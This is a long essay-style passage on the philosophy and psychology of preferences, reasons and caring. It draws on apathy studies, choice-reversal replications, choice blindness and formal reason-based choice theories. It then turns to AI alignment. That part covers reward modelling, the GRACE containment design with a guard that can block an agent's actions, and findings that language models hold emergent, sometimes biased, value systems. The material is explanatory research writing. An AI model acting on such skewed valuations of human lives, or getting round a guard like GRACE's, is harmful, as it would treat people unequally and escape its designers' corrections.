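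Researchers study motivation by offering people rewards for different amounts of effort. *The effect of Huntington's disease on cognitive and physical motivation* (2024) compared 17 patients with 22 healthy people of similar age. The patients were less willing to make a mental effort, even after the researchers accounted for their worse performance on the task. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in decisions about everyday activities.

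Aversion to effort does not explain every case of apathy. *Apathy and effort‐based decision‐making in Alzheimer's disease and subjective cognitive impairment* (Attaallah, Toniolo and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 people with Alzheimer's, 41 who felt that their thinking had declined, and 55 healthy people. The first two groups responded less to changes in the effort required, which differs from finding all effort more unpleasant. *Impaired value-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease apathy* (2024) found that apathetic patients were less likely than others to stick with the same option, though doing so would have been easier. They also missed no more turns than other patients, so they had not given up on the task.

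Apathy doesn't clearly refute the view that anyone who believes she has a reason is at least somewhat moved by it. The Parkinson's patient seems to believe that there is a reason to do the chore, and doesn't do it. But he may be slightly moved and much more strongly put off by the effort, which even a Humean about motivation can accept. Or, when he says there is a reason, he may mean only that other people expect him to do the chore. A counterexample would have to be someone who sincerely believes that he has a reason and feels no pull at all, and these experiments measure what people are willing to do, not whether they feel a pull.

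On Schroeder's theory, the patient has a reason to go for a walk because he wants to. On Williams's theory, he has a reason if sound deliberation from his existing motives would make him want to go, which it might if he is wrong about how exhausted he will be. Frankfurt could add that a man who is sorry to have lost interest in his walks still cares about them to some extent. A doctor who counts only how often he goes out would miss this. Apathy therefore doesn't always remove the attitudes on which Humeans base reasons, and a Humean can often say that an apathetic person has good reason to do things he never starts.

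Apathetic people may also misjudge their own condition. Attaallah and colleagues found that people who knew the Alzheimer's patients reported more apathy in them than the patients reported in themselves. The illness may explain this difference, but healthy people can also be wrong about what they want and why.

### Awarding custody and denying it

Decision theorists usually assume that a person's preference between two options doesn't depend on how we ask about it. In 1993 the psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky argued that people often don't already have a ranking of the options, and decide by looking for reasons that would justify one over the other. If so, asking differently might lead them to different reasons and a different decision.

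Shafir tested this with an imaginary custody case. The participants were jurors who had to decide which of two divorcing parents would have sole custody of an only child, and they knew only this:

| Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|
| Average income | Above-average income |
| Average health | Minor health problems |
| Average working hours | Lots of work-related travel |
| Reasonable rapport with the child | Very close relationship with the child |
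| Relatively stable social life | Extremely active social life |

Shafir asked one group which parent they would *award* custody to, and 64 per cent chose Parent B. He asked another group which parent they would *deny* custody, and 55 per cent also chose Parent B, so only 45 per cent would have let B have the child. Shafir's explanation was that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and Parent B has more of both.

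Attempts to repeat the finding have mostly failed. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, put the same case to thousands of people in several countries. They found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of attempts to repeat the study. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then repeated all eight of Shafir's original problems with 1,026 people. In the custody case, 54 per cent awarded custody to B and 48 per cent denied it, which is close to what we would expect if the question made no difference. Two problems about lotteries showed the effect Shafir had found, two other problems showed the opposite effect, and the remaining four, including the custody case, showed no effect.

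Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions no longer mean what they did. People who rated them now found Parent A, once neutral, rather good, since average working hours and a stable social life had become attractive. Shafir and Cheek wrote two versions with updated descriptions. In the first, which 552 people answered, 71 per cent awarded custody to the parent with more strengths and more weaknesses, and 57 per cent denied custody to the same parent. In the second, the two figures again totalled well over 100 per cent. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, still count only two of the original eight problems as successful replications.

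Shafir and Cheek registered their plans in advance, so their results are hard to dismiss as an attempt to blame the materials after a study failed. Some people may have read "deny" as "award", but that alone could produce a majority for the same parent in both groups only if most of one group made the mistake. The effect therefore seems to be real, but it requires carefully chosen descriptions and is less general than the original study suggested.

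The failed replications don't show that people's preferences are stable either. In one problem, about two political candidates, the result was the reverse of the original finding. Only 9 per cent voted *for* the candidate with more strengths and weaknesses, but when asked whom to vote *against*, 29 per cent kept that candidate by voting against the other. Chandrashekar and colleagues favour the explanation that people feel more need to justify choosing than rejecting, so when they choose, they exaggerate whatever difference they see. But carelessness is also a serious possible explanation here, because the same gap would appear if about a quarter of the second group had misread the question.

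The new custody results are a problem for the view that a preference is a settled attitude that we can discover by asking. At least some of the jurors apparently had no such attitude towards the two parents until the question prompted them to form one. The formal account could still be right as a standard of rationality, since people can fall short of a standard. Someone could also defend the jurors with Maurice's argument, saying that awarding custody and denying it are different acts, but that kind of argument would excuse almost any inconsistency.

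This result threatens Humeans less than it might seem to. The jurors' preferences were about strangers described in five phrases, and both groups presumably cared about the child. That concern could be stable without determining how much a parent's travelling matters compared with a close relationship. The result does suggest that what a person cares about often leaves her decision open, and that even the wording of a question can then settle it. For Street, there may be no fact about which parent such a juror has most reason to choose until the juror has worked out which consideration matters more to her. An objectivist can say that there is a right answer and that the wording led some jurors away from it.

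### Defending a choice one did not make

Unlike the custody study, the experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to change people's answers. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

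People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said later that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman and was then shown a dark-haired one might say that he chose her for her dark hair. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

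Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the explanation that some participants noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. Hall (2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions, where one might expect people to pay more attention.

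The man who cites the woman's dark hair is wrong about his motivating reason, because the woman he originally chose didn't have dark hair. This doesn't show that people always invent their reasons. Johansson and colleagues also heard explanations that fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who was looking solemn. But since the false explanations sound just like the true ones, we can't tell them apart by how sincere or confident the speaker is.

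The experiment is a problem mainly for arguments that rely on what people say about their own motives. Callard's music student and Katsafanas the runner both describe why they kept going, and such descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem, especially when the person already knows how things turned out. The experiment has no direct bearing on normative reasons. Dark hair might be a good reason to find someone attractive even if it played no part in the choice, and a doctor who prescribes the right drug has a reason to prescribe it whether or not she can explain her choice.

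Maurice, likewise, may sincerely believe that he chose the mountains to avoid being a coward, but he might have explained a choice he never made just as convincingly. Other signs that he cares about not being a coward would be better evidence than his explanation.

The faces and jams meant little to the people who chose them. Nadia would notice if she set out for the hospital and ended up at the concert. Something she cares about, in Frankfurt's sense, should be much harder to switch without her knowledge than a momentary liking for a face. But this is only a reasonable guess, since the experiments didn't test anything that people had cared about for years.

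## Modelling a person: preferences alone or the reasons behind them

If people can sincerely explain choices they never made, it may seem safest to ignore their explanations and describe a person only by her preferences. A preference-only model contains her options, her ranking of them and, when the results are uncertain, her estimate of how likely each result is. If Nadia ranks going to the hospital above going to the concert, we predict that she will go to the hospital and advise her to do so.

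Suppose her sister Mira has the same ranking. Nadia wants to visit because their brother would otherwise be alone, and Mira because a visit will please their mother. Then a friend of their brother's offers to sit with him for the evening. Nadia will probably go to the concert after all, while Mira will probably still go to the hospital. We couldn't have predicted this difference from their rankings of the two original options, which were identical. An adviser who knew only Nadia's ranking wouldn't see why she should hear about the friend's offer.

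A defender of the model can answer that going to the concert while a friend sits with her brother is a different outcome, and that Nadia and Mira ranked it differently all along. Perhaps they did, but unless we know their reasons, we have to find out separately how each of them ranks it, and do the same again the next time something changes.

### Opposite desires, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a difficulty that would remain even if we could predict everything a person did. They model her as a reward function R, which gives a number to each thing she might do in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

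With two options, the trouble is easy to see:

| | Hospital | Concert | How she chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility u | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest | Hospital |
| Utility −u | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest | Hospital |

The woman in the bottom row hates visiting her brother and always does what she hates most. She would behave exactly like the woman in the top row however many choices we watched, because reversing both the desires and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Changing the zero point or unit of utility is harmless by comparison, since it never alters the ranking of options.

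Armstrong and Mindermann show that the two rows are about equally simple, although most of us would dismiss the bottom one as contrived and choose the top one as the simpler description. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and adding little more than two minus signs turns a program for one row into a program for the other.

Some even stranger descriptions are among the simplest. In one, Nadia wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants at every moment to do exactly what she is doing. Any complete description of her contains enough information to work out her behaviour, and we can construct either of these two from her behaviour in a few short steps. So neither can be much longer than the shortest complete description.

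A believable description is probably longer, because it has to include her biases, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include its size for each good. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the believable description was the shortest.

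This matters a great deal for advice, but it doesn't affect prediction. Someone who wanted to help would drive the woman in the top row to the hospital and take the woman in the bottom row to the concert.

A theorist who identifies preferences with choices can reply that both women prefer the hospital by definition. That avoids the problem, but then nobody could ever choose what she prefers less, and an adviser could never tell her that she had. If preferences are attitudes, we need some further assumption, such as that people mostly do what they think will get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people must already share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. Facts about Nadia's feelings or her brain might also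 help, but we would first have to decide which facts were signs of liking something.

### Options as bundles of properties

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give a formal theory of how this might work. They start from a set of options, each of which has various properties. At any time only some of these properties matter to the person, and together they make up her motivational state, M. Dietrich and List call the properties in M "motivating reasons", in a broad sense that covers anything that may affect her preferences. Write x ≿ᴹ y if she likes x at least as much as y in state M. The theory has two conditions:

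1. If x and y have exactly the same properties among those in M, she is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties come to matter to her, but neither x nor y has any of the new ones, her preference between x and y stays the same.

Dietrich and List then prove a theorem. It assumes that if two sets of properties are both possible motivational states, so is the set of properties they have in common. Her preferences across all possible states satisfy the two conditions if and only if there is a single *weighing relation* ⊒, which ranks bundles of properties, such that for every state M:

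x ≿ᴹ y if and only if {properties in M that x has} ⊒ {properties in M that y has}

The conditions guarantee this because they leave nothing else for her preference to depend on. Suppose x has the same bundle in two different states, and so does y. Then neither option has any property that matters in only one of those states, so by condition 2 we can ignore such properties. By condition 1, we can also replace x or y with any other option that has the same bundle.

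In the simplest version of the theory, each property has a numerical weight and she adds them up. Here are four properties for Nadia:

| Property | Concert | Hospital | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| My brother is alone | Yes | No | −4 |
| I hear the band | Yes | No | +3 |
| I have a long tram ride | No | Yes | −1 |
| My mother is pleased | No | Yes | +2 |

"My brother is alone" appears under the concert because he will be alone all evening if she goes there. When all four properties matter to her, the concert scores −4 + 3 = −1 and the hospital scores −1 + 2 = 1, so she prefers the hospital. Suppose that she is getting ready to go out with friends and his being alone stops mattering to her. The concert then scores 3 and the hospital still scores 1, so she prefers the concert. When she notices a missed call from him, his being alone matters to her again, and she prefers the hospital.

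Her weights stayed the same, and so did her beliefs, since she could have told anyone who asked that he was alone. Standard decision theory cannot represent such a change, because on that theory new information can alter a person's preferences between gambles, but her ranking of fully described outcomes is fixed.

The theory also handles the friend's offer. If the friend sits with Nadia's brother, the concert has only one of the four properties, that she hears the band, so it scores 3 and she goes. Suppose Mira doesn't mind their brother being alone but gives a weight of 5 to pleasing their mother, and her other weights are the same as Nadia's. For her, the hospital scores 4 and the concert 3, whether or not the friend is there. Four weights are enough to rank all sixteen possible bundles, so we can predict choices that neither sister has faced.

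Weights may not simply add up. Nadia may enjoy a band but think that, while her brother lies alone, going to a concert is worse than staying at home. Hearing the band would then count for an option in some circumstances and against it in others. The general theory allows this, but we would have to learn how she ranks whole bundles, which would make prediction harder.

### How much can shifting attention explain?

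Dietrich and List show that the weighing relation can go in a circle even when a person's preferences in each state don't. They imagine three cars: the Monster Hummer is fast and big, the Sports Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Family Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer might weigh speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. This can't happen if, for every combination of properties, some option has only those properties. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only environmentally friendly, the buyer would have to put the three properties in order.

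If the options on offer also affect what matters to the buyer, the buyer's choices can go in a circle. Suppose the buyer compares two cars at a time and considers only the properties that distinguish them. With some weighings of those properties, the buyer will choose the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. Broome's Maurice may be like this, if cowardice matters to him only when he could have gone mountaineering. So may Shafir's jurors, if the wording of the question affects which of a parent's properties matter to them. Dietrich and List's later paper, *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016), develops the theory to explain and predict individual choices.

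The danger is that we could explain almost any choice by supposing that the right property came to mind at the right moment. Dietrich and List's defence of condition 2 raises the same worry. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then it starts to matter to him whether a dinner includes Bordeaux, and he prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. This looks like a counterexample, but they answer that another property, such as whether the food is sophisticated, must have started to matter as well. That is plausible about this man, but they could give a similar answer whatever he did. We need evidence besides his choice, such as what he has been reading or complaining about.

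Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to this theory too. If we reverse all Nadia's weights and assume that she always takes the option with the lowest score, the concert scores 1 and the hospital −1, and she still goes to the hospital. Knowing someone's reasons improves predictions, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a property attracts or repels them.

### Why do these properties matter to her?

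Dietrich and List deliberately leave this question open. They mention three accounts of how a property comes to motivate someone. She may only need to be able to tell which options have it, she may have to understand what it is like, or it may have to hold her attention. The missed call fits the third account, and picturing the ward fits the second. But these accounts only describe the conditions under which a property motivates someone. They don't explain why Nadia, once she attends to it, is troubled that her brother is alone but not that a stranger in the next bed is. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2014), a summary for a talk, describes the model as specifying which properties a person "cares about". The model therefore takes her caring as an input and does not derive it.

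They also propose a second use for the mathematics. If we replace M with N, the set of properties that really are normative reasons for her, the weighing relation yields the preferences she *ought* to have. A politician who supports invading a country for its cheap oil is moved by a property that doesn't belong in N. A person can also be moved by the right properties but weigh them badly. The theory doesn't specify which properties belong in N, which is largely what Frankfurt, Street and Parfit disagree about.

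A follower of Frankfurt would add Nadia's commitments to the model. Because she loves her brother, she is committed to continuing to care that he is alone. Someone who has just seen a sad film about a hospital might have the same motivational state and weights tonight without that commitment. We would predict that Nadia will still want to visit next week and that the other person may not. If Nadia forgets about her brother while dressing for the concert, an adviser who went by her current preferences would help her find her ticket, but a Frankfurtian adviser would remind her of him because she still loves him.

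A follower of Street would use the person's own values and the facts to work out which properties belong in N, so Nadia could be wrong about her reasons even when she has forgotten nothing. Her weights could be wrong in the same way. If she values her brother's recovery far more than music, but weighs the tram ride as if it were a day's journey, she is making a mistake by her own standards.

A follower of Parfit who thinks that suffering gives everyone reasons would include his being alone in N whatever Nadia values. Even if his being alone has never mattered to her, the Parfitian would tell her that there is a reason to visit. A follower of Frankfurt or Street would first ask what else she cares about or values. A Kantian would give the same advice as the Parfitian, but would base it on a principle that any agent must use in weighing reasons.

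These additions make little difference to predicting where Nadia will be tonight. A reason she doesn't recognise won't affect what she does, so an objectivist and a Humean can predict her choice using the same M and the same weights, though they differ about when to call that choice a mistake.

### Is valuing a belief about what is good?

A simpler proposal is that, for a rational person, wanting something goes along with believing it would be good. We could then replace the weights in the model with beliefs. This would appeal to many objectivists, since beliefs can be true or false.

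The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988), argued that the proposal conflicts with decision theory. For any proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A would be good. Let P(A) be how likely the person thinks A is, and V(A) how strongly she desires it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that, for a rational person:

V(A) = P(A°)

Lewis later gave a shorter version of his proof, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out as follows:

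1. The thesis holds both before and after she learns something new.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires A. Bradley and List call this the *invariance requirement*.
3. So P(A°) = V(A) = her desire for A after learning A = P(A° | A), the probability she gives to A° if A is true.
4. So A and A° must be independent, meaning that A's being true makes A° neither more nor less likely.
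5. But even if they are independent to begin with, she can learn something that makes them dependent.
6. So a person who updates her beliefs in the normal way can't always satisfy both the thesis and the invariance requirement.

Let A be "my brother has company this evening". Nadia thinks it as likely as not that he has company, and as likely as not that company would be good for him (A°). She sees no connection between the two, so each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼. A nurse tells her, "Either he has company already, or it would be good if he had some." This rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a probability of ⅓ each. A° is true in two of them, so P(A°) is now ⅔. But if A is true, only two combinations remain, and A° is true in just one, so P(A° | A) is ½. By the thesis, her desire that he should have company is now ⅔ and would fall to ½ if she learned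 that he had it, which the invariance requirement doesn't allow.

Bradley and List reply that her desire *should* change in a case like this. The nurse's remark mixes a fact about the ward with a claim about value, and so it makes one depend on the other. If Nadia then learns that he has company, she has less reason to think that company would be good, and it is no surprise that she wants it less. They also describe a way to keep the two apart. Treat each possible world as a pair, with a factual part f and an evaluative part v, and suppose that the person's probabilities multiply:

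P(f, v) = P(f) × P(v)

If facts and values are independent in her mind, learning only facts leaves her beliefs about value unchanged, so the thesis and the invariance requirement can both hold. There is little reason to accept the invariance requirement when facts and values aren't independent for her.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) adds that the requirement conflicts with the version of decision theory Lewis used, in which V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Its example is someone who is almost certain to survive the day and so won't be very excited to hear that she will. Lewis's proof therefore seems to fail as a general argument against the thesis.

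A more ordinary problem, however, is that the thesis leaves out how good things are. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall out of a boat. We are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, and nearly certain that it would be good to save both. On the thesis, we should want these outcomes about equally, but most of us would think it about twice as desirable to save both.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. If saving one friend has a goodness of 1 and saving both has a goodness of 2, a rational person who is sure of this will want to save both twice as much as to save one. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this proposal. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable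 conditions only in trivial cases.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. If "good" means something like "what I approve of", then A° becomes a different proposition whenever Nadia's attitudes change. Lewis's proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that A° stays the same. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it "too easy", since we would have no reason to call such a proposition a claim about objective goodness. An objectivist can fairly make this objection, but Street presumably would not, because she thinks that truths about value depend on the valuer.

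The dispute over Lewis's proof is therefore less relevant to where reasons come from than it first seemed. A Humean can accept that desires are linked to beliefs about what is good by taking "good" to mean what would satisfy a person's considered desires. The person's beliefs about what is good would then be beliefs about those desires. The thesis that desire and belief are linked also concerns only rational people. In practice people can think something is good and not want it, like Zhang's music lover, so we have to record what they want separately from what they think is good.

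### Plans

A model of Nadia's beliefs, preferences and reasons still leaves out her intentions, such as the one she forms on Monday when she decides to visit her brother on Thursday. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), argues that an intention like this is a distinct state of mind, not a combination of desires and beliefs. Deliberation takes time, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so it helps to settle some matters in advance.

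Intentions have to meet demands that desires don't. Nadia can want to visit and want to hear the band on the same evening, but she can't rationally intend to do both if she knows that they clash. Her plan also doesn't yet include how she will get to the hospital, and she has to work that out before it is too late. Plans also limit the options a person needs to consider. Bratman plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday and could take an afternoon limousine to the airport, but he has arranged to meet an old friend then. He therefore compares only the cab and the bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost in the ordinary way.

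Plans also resist revision. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds when he arrives that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might reasonably choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements, and the better evening may not be worth the trouble. So he can reasonably go to the play even though he would have chosen differently if deciding from scratch. If we knew only his updated preferences between the two evenings, we would wrongly predict that he would leave.

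A defender of the preference-only model could count the trouble of rethinking as one more disadvantage of changing course. Bratman partly agrees, since he thinks that practical rationality is fundamentally about satisfying rational desires and that planning is worthwhile because it serves them. But people can't keep calculating whether to reconsider, because the calculation would use up the time they were trying to save. They mostly rely on habit, and Bratman counts a habit as reasonable if it serves their desires well enough in the long run.

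Plans help most when preferences don't settle a choice. Because Nadia couldn't compare the concert with the visit, two exchanges could lose her a free drink. If she had settled on the visit after the first exchange, she would have had no reason to consider the second. She could have done this without preferring the visit or caring about it in Frankfurt's sense, just as people intend to keep dental appointments they don't care about in that sense. An adviser who knows her decision can tell her when the tram leaves without asking her to choose again.

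Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, deny that intentions are a separate kind of state from beliefs. They argue that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of one's practical reasoning, that one will do it. If they are right, plans are a special kind of belief. Nadia's mother may be as sure as Nadia is that Nadia will visit on Thursday, because Nadia usually keeps her word. But only Nadia's own belief would commit her to finding out about the tram, and a model that recorded only the probabilities of beliefs would leave out this difference.

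## Preferences, reasons and caring in models of AI

An AI assistant that helps Nadia plan her evening needs a model of what she wants. Researchers in *AI alignment*, who try to make AI systems act according to human values, disagree about whether a record of her preferences is enough. They also disagree about whether the assistant itself values anything or acts for reasons.

### Building preferences out of reasons

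Alignment methods mostly start from preferences. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, fit a *reward function* that gives each answer a number, and then adjust the system so that its answers score higher. People make mistakes, so programs that infer preferences from choices usually allow for some randomness. On the most common assumption, the probability that someone chooses an option c depends on its expected utility:

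P(c) is proportional to exp(β × EU(c))

Here β measures how reliably Nadia chooses the better option. With her earlier figures of 0.8 for the hospital and 0.7 for the concert, she goes to the hospital about 73 per cent of the time if β is 10 and half the time if β is 0.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many human mistakes are systematic, not random. They would rather assume that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, so a habit may be a way to save the time and memory that planning takes. This assumption might also exclude the perverse descriptions that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed.

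Their main objection is that people often construct preferences from reasons that involve *thick evaluative concepts*, such as "helpful" and "honest", which both describe and evaluate. A system can't apply such a concept by checking for a single observable feature. To judge whether an action was helpful, it has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made that easier.

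Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages: *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Call the person Lena, and add a second country that is just as unfree and slightly less secure. The scores are invented:

| Option | Political freedom | Material security |
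|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Move to country A | 1 | 8 |
| Move to country B | 1 | 6 |

1. *Evaluate.* A separate procedure applies each concept. Staying comes first for freedom and last for security.
2. *Commensurate.* Another procedure combines these results as far as it can. Country A ranks above country B, because it is more secure and no less free. Whether it ranks above staying depends on how Lena compares the two values. If she insists on a security score of at least 4, staying is ruled out. If no amount of security could make up for lost freedom, staying comes first. If she can't compare them, the procedure leaves a gap in the ranking.
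3. *Decide.* A final procedure chooses an action from the ranking, gaps included. It can at least avoid country B.

A utility function assigns every option a number, so any two options can be compared. An assistant using one that averaged the two columns would score staying at 5.5 and country A at 4.5, and would advise Lena to stay, even though she had never decided how much security she would give up for freedom. An assistant using the three-stage model could show her that her reasons don't settle the matter.

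The model describes how people decide, so its reasons are motivating reasons. These may include desires, evaluative judgements or acts of will like those Chang describes, so both Humeans and objectivists could use the model. But like Dietrich and List's theory, it can fit almost any choice unless we have other evidence of how the person combined her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that we may learn too little from decisions alone about which concepts someone applied. They suggest that AI systems trained on large amounts of text could help, since these systems seem to have learned roughly how people use evaluative words.

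### Thick models of value and the case for thin ones

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to companies and markets. A person opens a social media app because she wants to feel close to her friends. The app measures her engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each of these measures reflects less of what she wanted than the one before.

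A preference ordering doesn't record where a preference came from. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ordering is the same in both cases. It also leaves out her reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because she wants to be there for her children. When two groups disagree about free speech, their rankings show that they differ but not what arguments each could offer the other, so the dispute looks like a disagreement over ice cream. If only preferences are recorded, a society's rejection of slavery likewise looks like an arbitrary change of taste.

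Some developers write down values in ordinary language instead. Edelman and colleagues think plain text has too little structure to support reliable reasoning about values. They recommend *thick models of value*, which would limit what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. If someone asked for health advice, an assistant with such a model might find out that she wanted vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

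Frankfurt's distinction between wanting and caring already separates some preferences from values. A woman who scrolls for hours and would be glad to lose the urge wants to scroll but doesn't care about scrolling. Edelman and colleagues also want models to recognise what most people would accept as legitimate values, such as love and community. By that standard, a man's wholehearted caring about turning on radios might not count as a legitimate value, although on Frankfurt's view the radios would be important to him. Anyone building a thick model therefore has to decide whether a person's own attitudes are enough to make something a value.

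Preference models have advantages, some of which their critics acknowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful", and they want any replacement to be as compact as a utility function. A full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would help little with new choices. Preference models are also easy to test, because researchers can fit them to some of a person's choices and predict the others. By contrast, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Defenders can also say that preference models are neutral, since researchers can use them to describe what a person chooses without judging whether she ought to want it.

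Edelman and colleagues dispute this neutrality. One could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so someone has to select a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, we might ask whether she would tell an unkind truth or keep a promise under pressure, but we know to ask this only because we already understand integrity. Economists who exclude choices influenced by addiction also rely on a judgement that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

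This shows that preference models aren't entirely neutral. Still, designers who select the questions leave the answers to the person, while designers who decide which answers express legitimate values do not. Designers wary of imposing their own values therefore have some reason to choose the thinner model, though a company that profits from compulsive scrolling could defend itself with the same argument.

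### GRACE: reasons without caring

The models so far represent a user's reasons. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose giving an AI system a store of moral reasons that is separate from its goals. They think that most systems merge the two in a single process, which makes it hard to see why a system acted as it did or to correct it. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, has three parts:

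- A *moral module* works out which types of action are permissible.
- A *decision-making module*, which can be almost any AI agent, chooses an action of a permissible type that serves its goal.
- A *guard* checks that action and can block it.

The moral module relies on rules called *defaults*, each of which treats a certain kind of fact as a reason for a certain type of action. A stronger default can override a weaker one without deleting it. In the paper's main example, a therapy assistant begins with two:

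1. If information is sensitive, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Because his location is sensitive, the first default leads the assistant to protect it, so the assistant does nothing. A *moral advisor* outside the system then reports that this was wrong and explains why. The moral module adds a third default, ranked above the first:

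3. If self-harm is foreseeable, report the risk.

Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The second and third defaults then conflict, and the module does not rank them, so it permits either action. The choice is left to the decision-making module, which might estimate how likely the patient is to carry out his plan. If that module decides to report the risk by telephone, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

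The assistant can do all this without caring about the patient. Its defaults rest on the authority of the moral advisor, who may be a user, a committee of experts or a set of publicly agreed principles. Jahn and colleagues treat the system only *as if* it were a moral agent, and say that their approach doesn't depend on there being a single ethical truth.

Humeans can say that the patient's danger is a reason for the people who design and advise the system, because those people care about patients. On this view, the assistant applies their reasons and has none of its own. An objectivist would say that the danger is a reason for anyone who can respond to reasons and can help, and that an advisor who overlooked it would be mistaken. The design works equally well under either view, because it needs only the defaults and a source of corrections.

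*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a system hasn't recognised a prohibition merely because an external mechanism stops it from acting. GRACE's moral module does more than stop actions, since it represents considerations and draws conclusions from them, but it would do this equally well if its defaults were cruel.

### How consistent are language models?

A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word or part of a word in huge amounts of text and is then trained further to follow instructions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models have consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them.

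The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

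This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Among the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

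Later studies confirm some of this and complicate the rest. A model may choose an option because of its position or label. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that an option's utility not depend on its label. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and combined the results, but a model that always answered "A" would then look indifferent between all the options.

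Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that models' choices often form cycles. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several preference orderings often explained the inconsistencies better than one utility function. Suppose a model follows each of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so its usual choices form a cycle even though every ordering is consistent.

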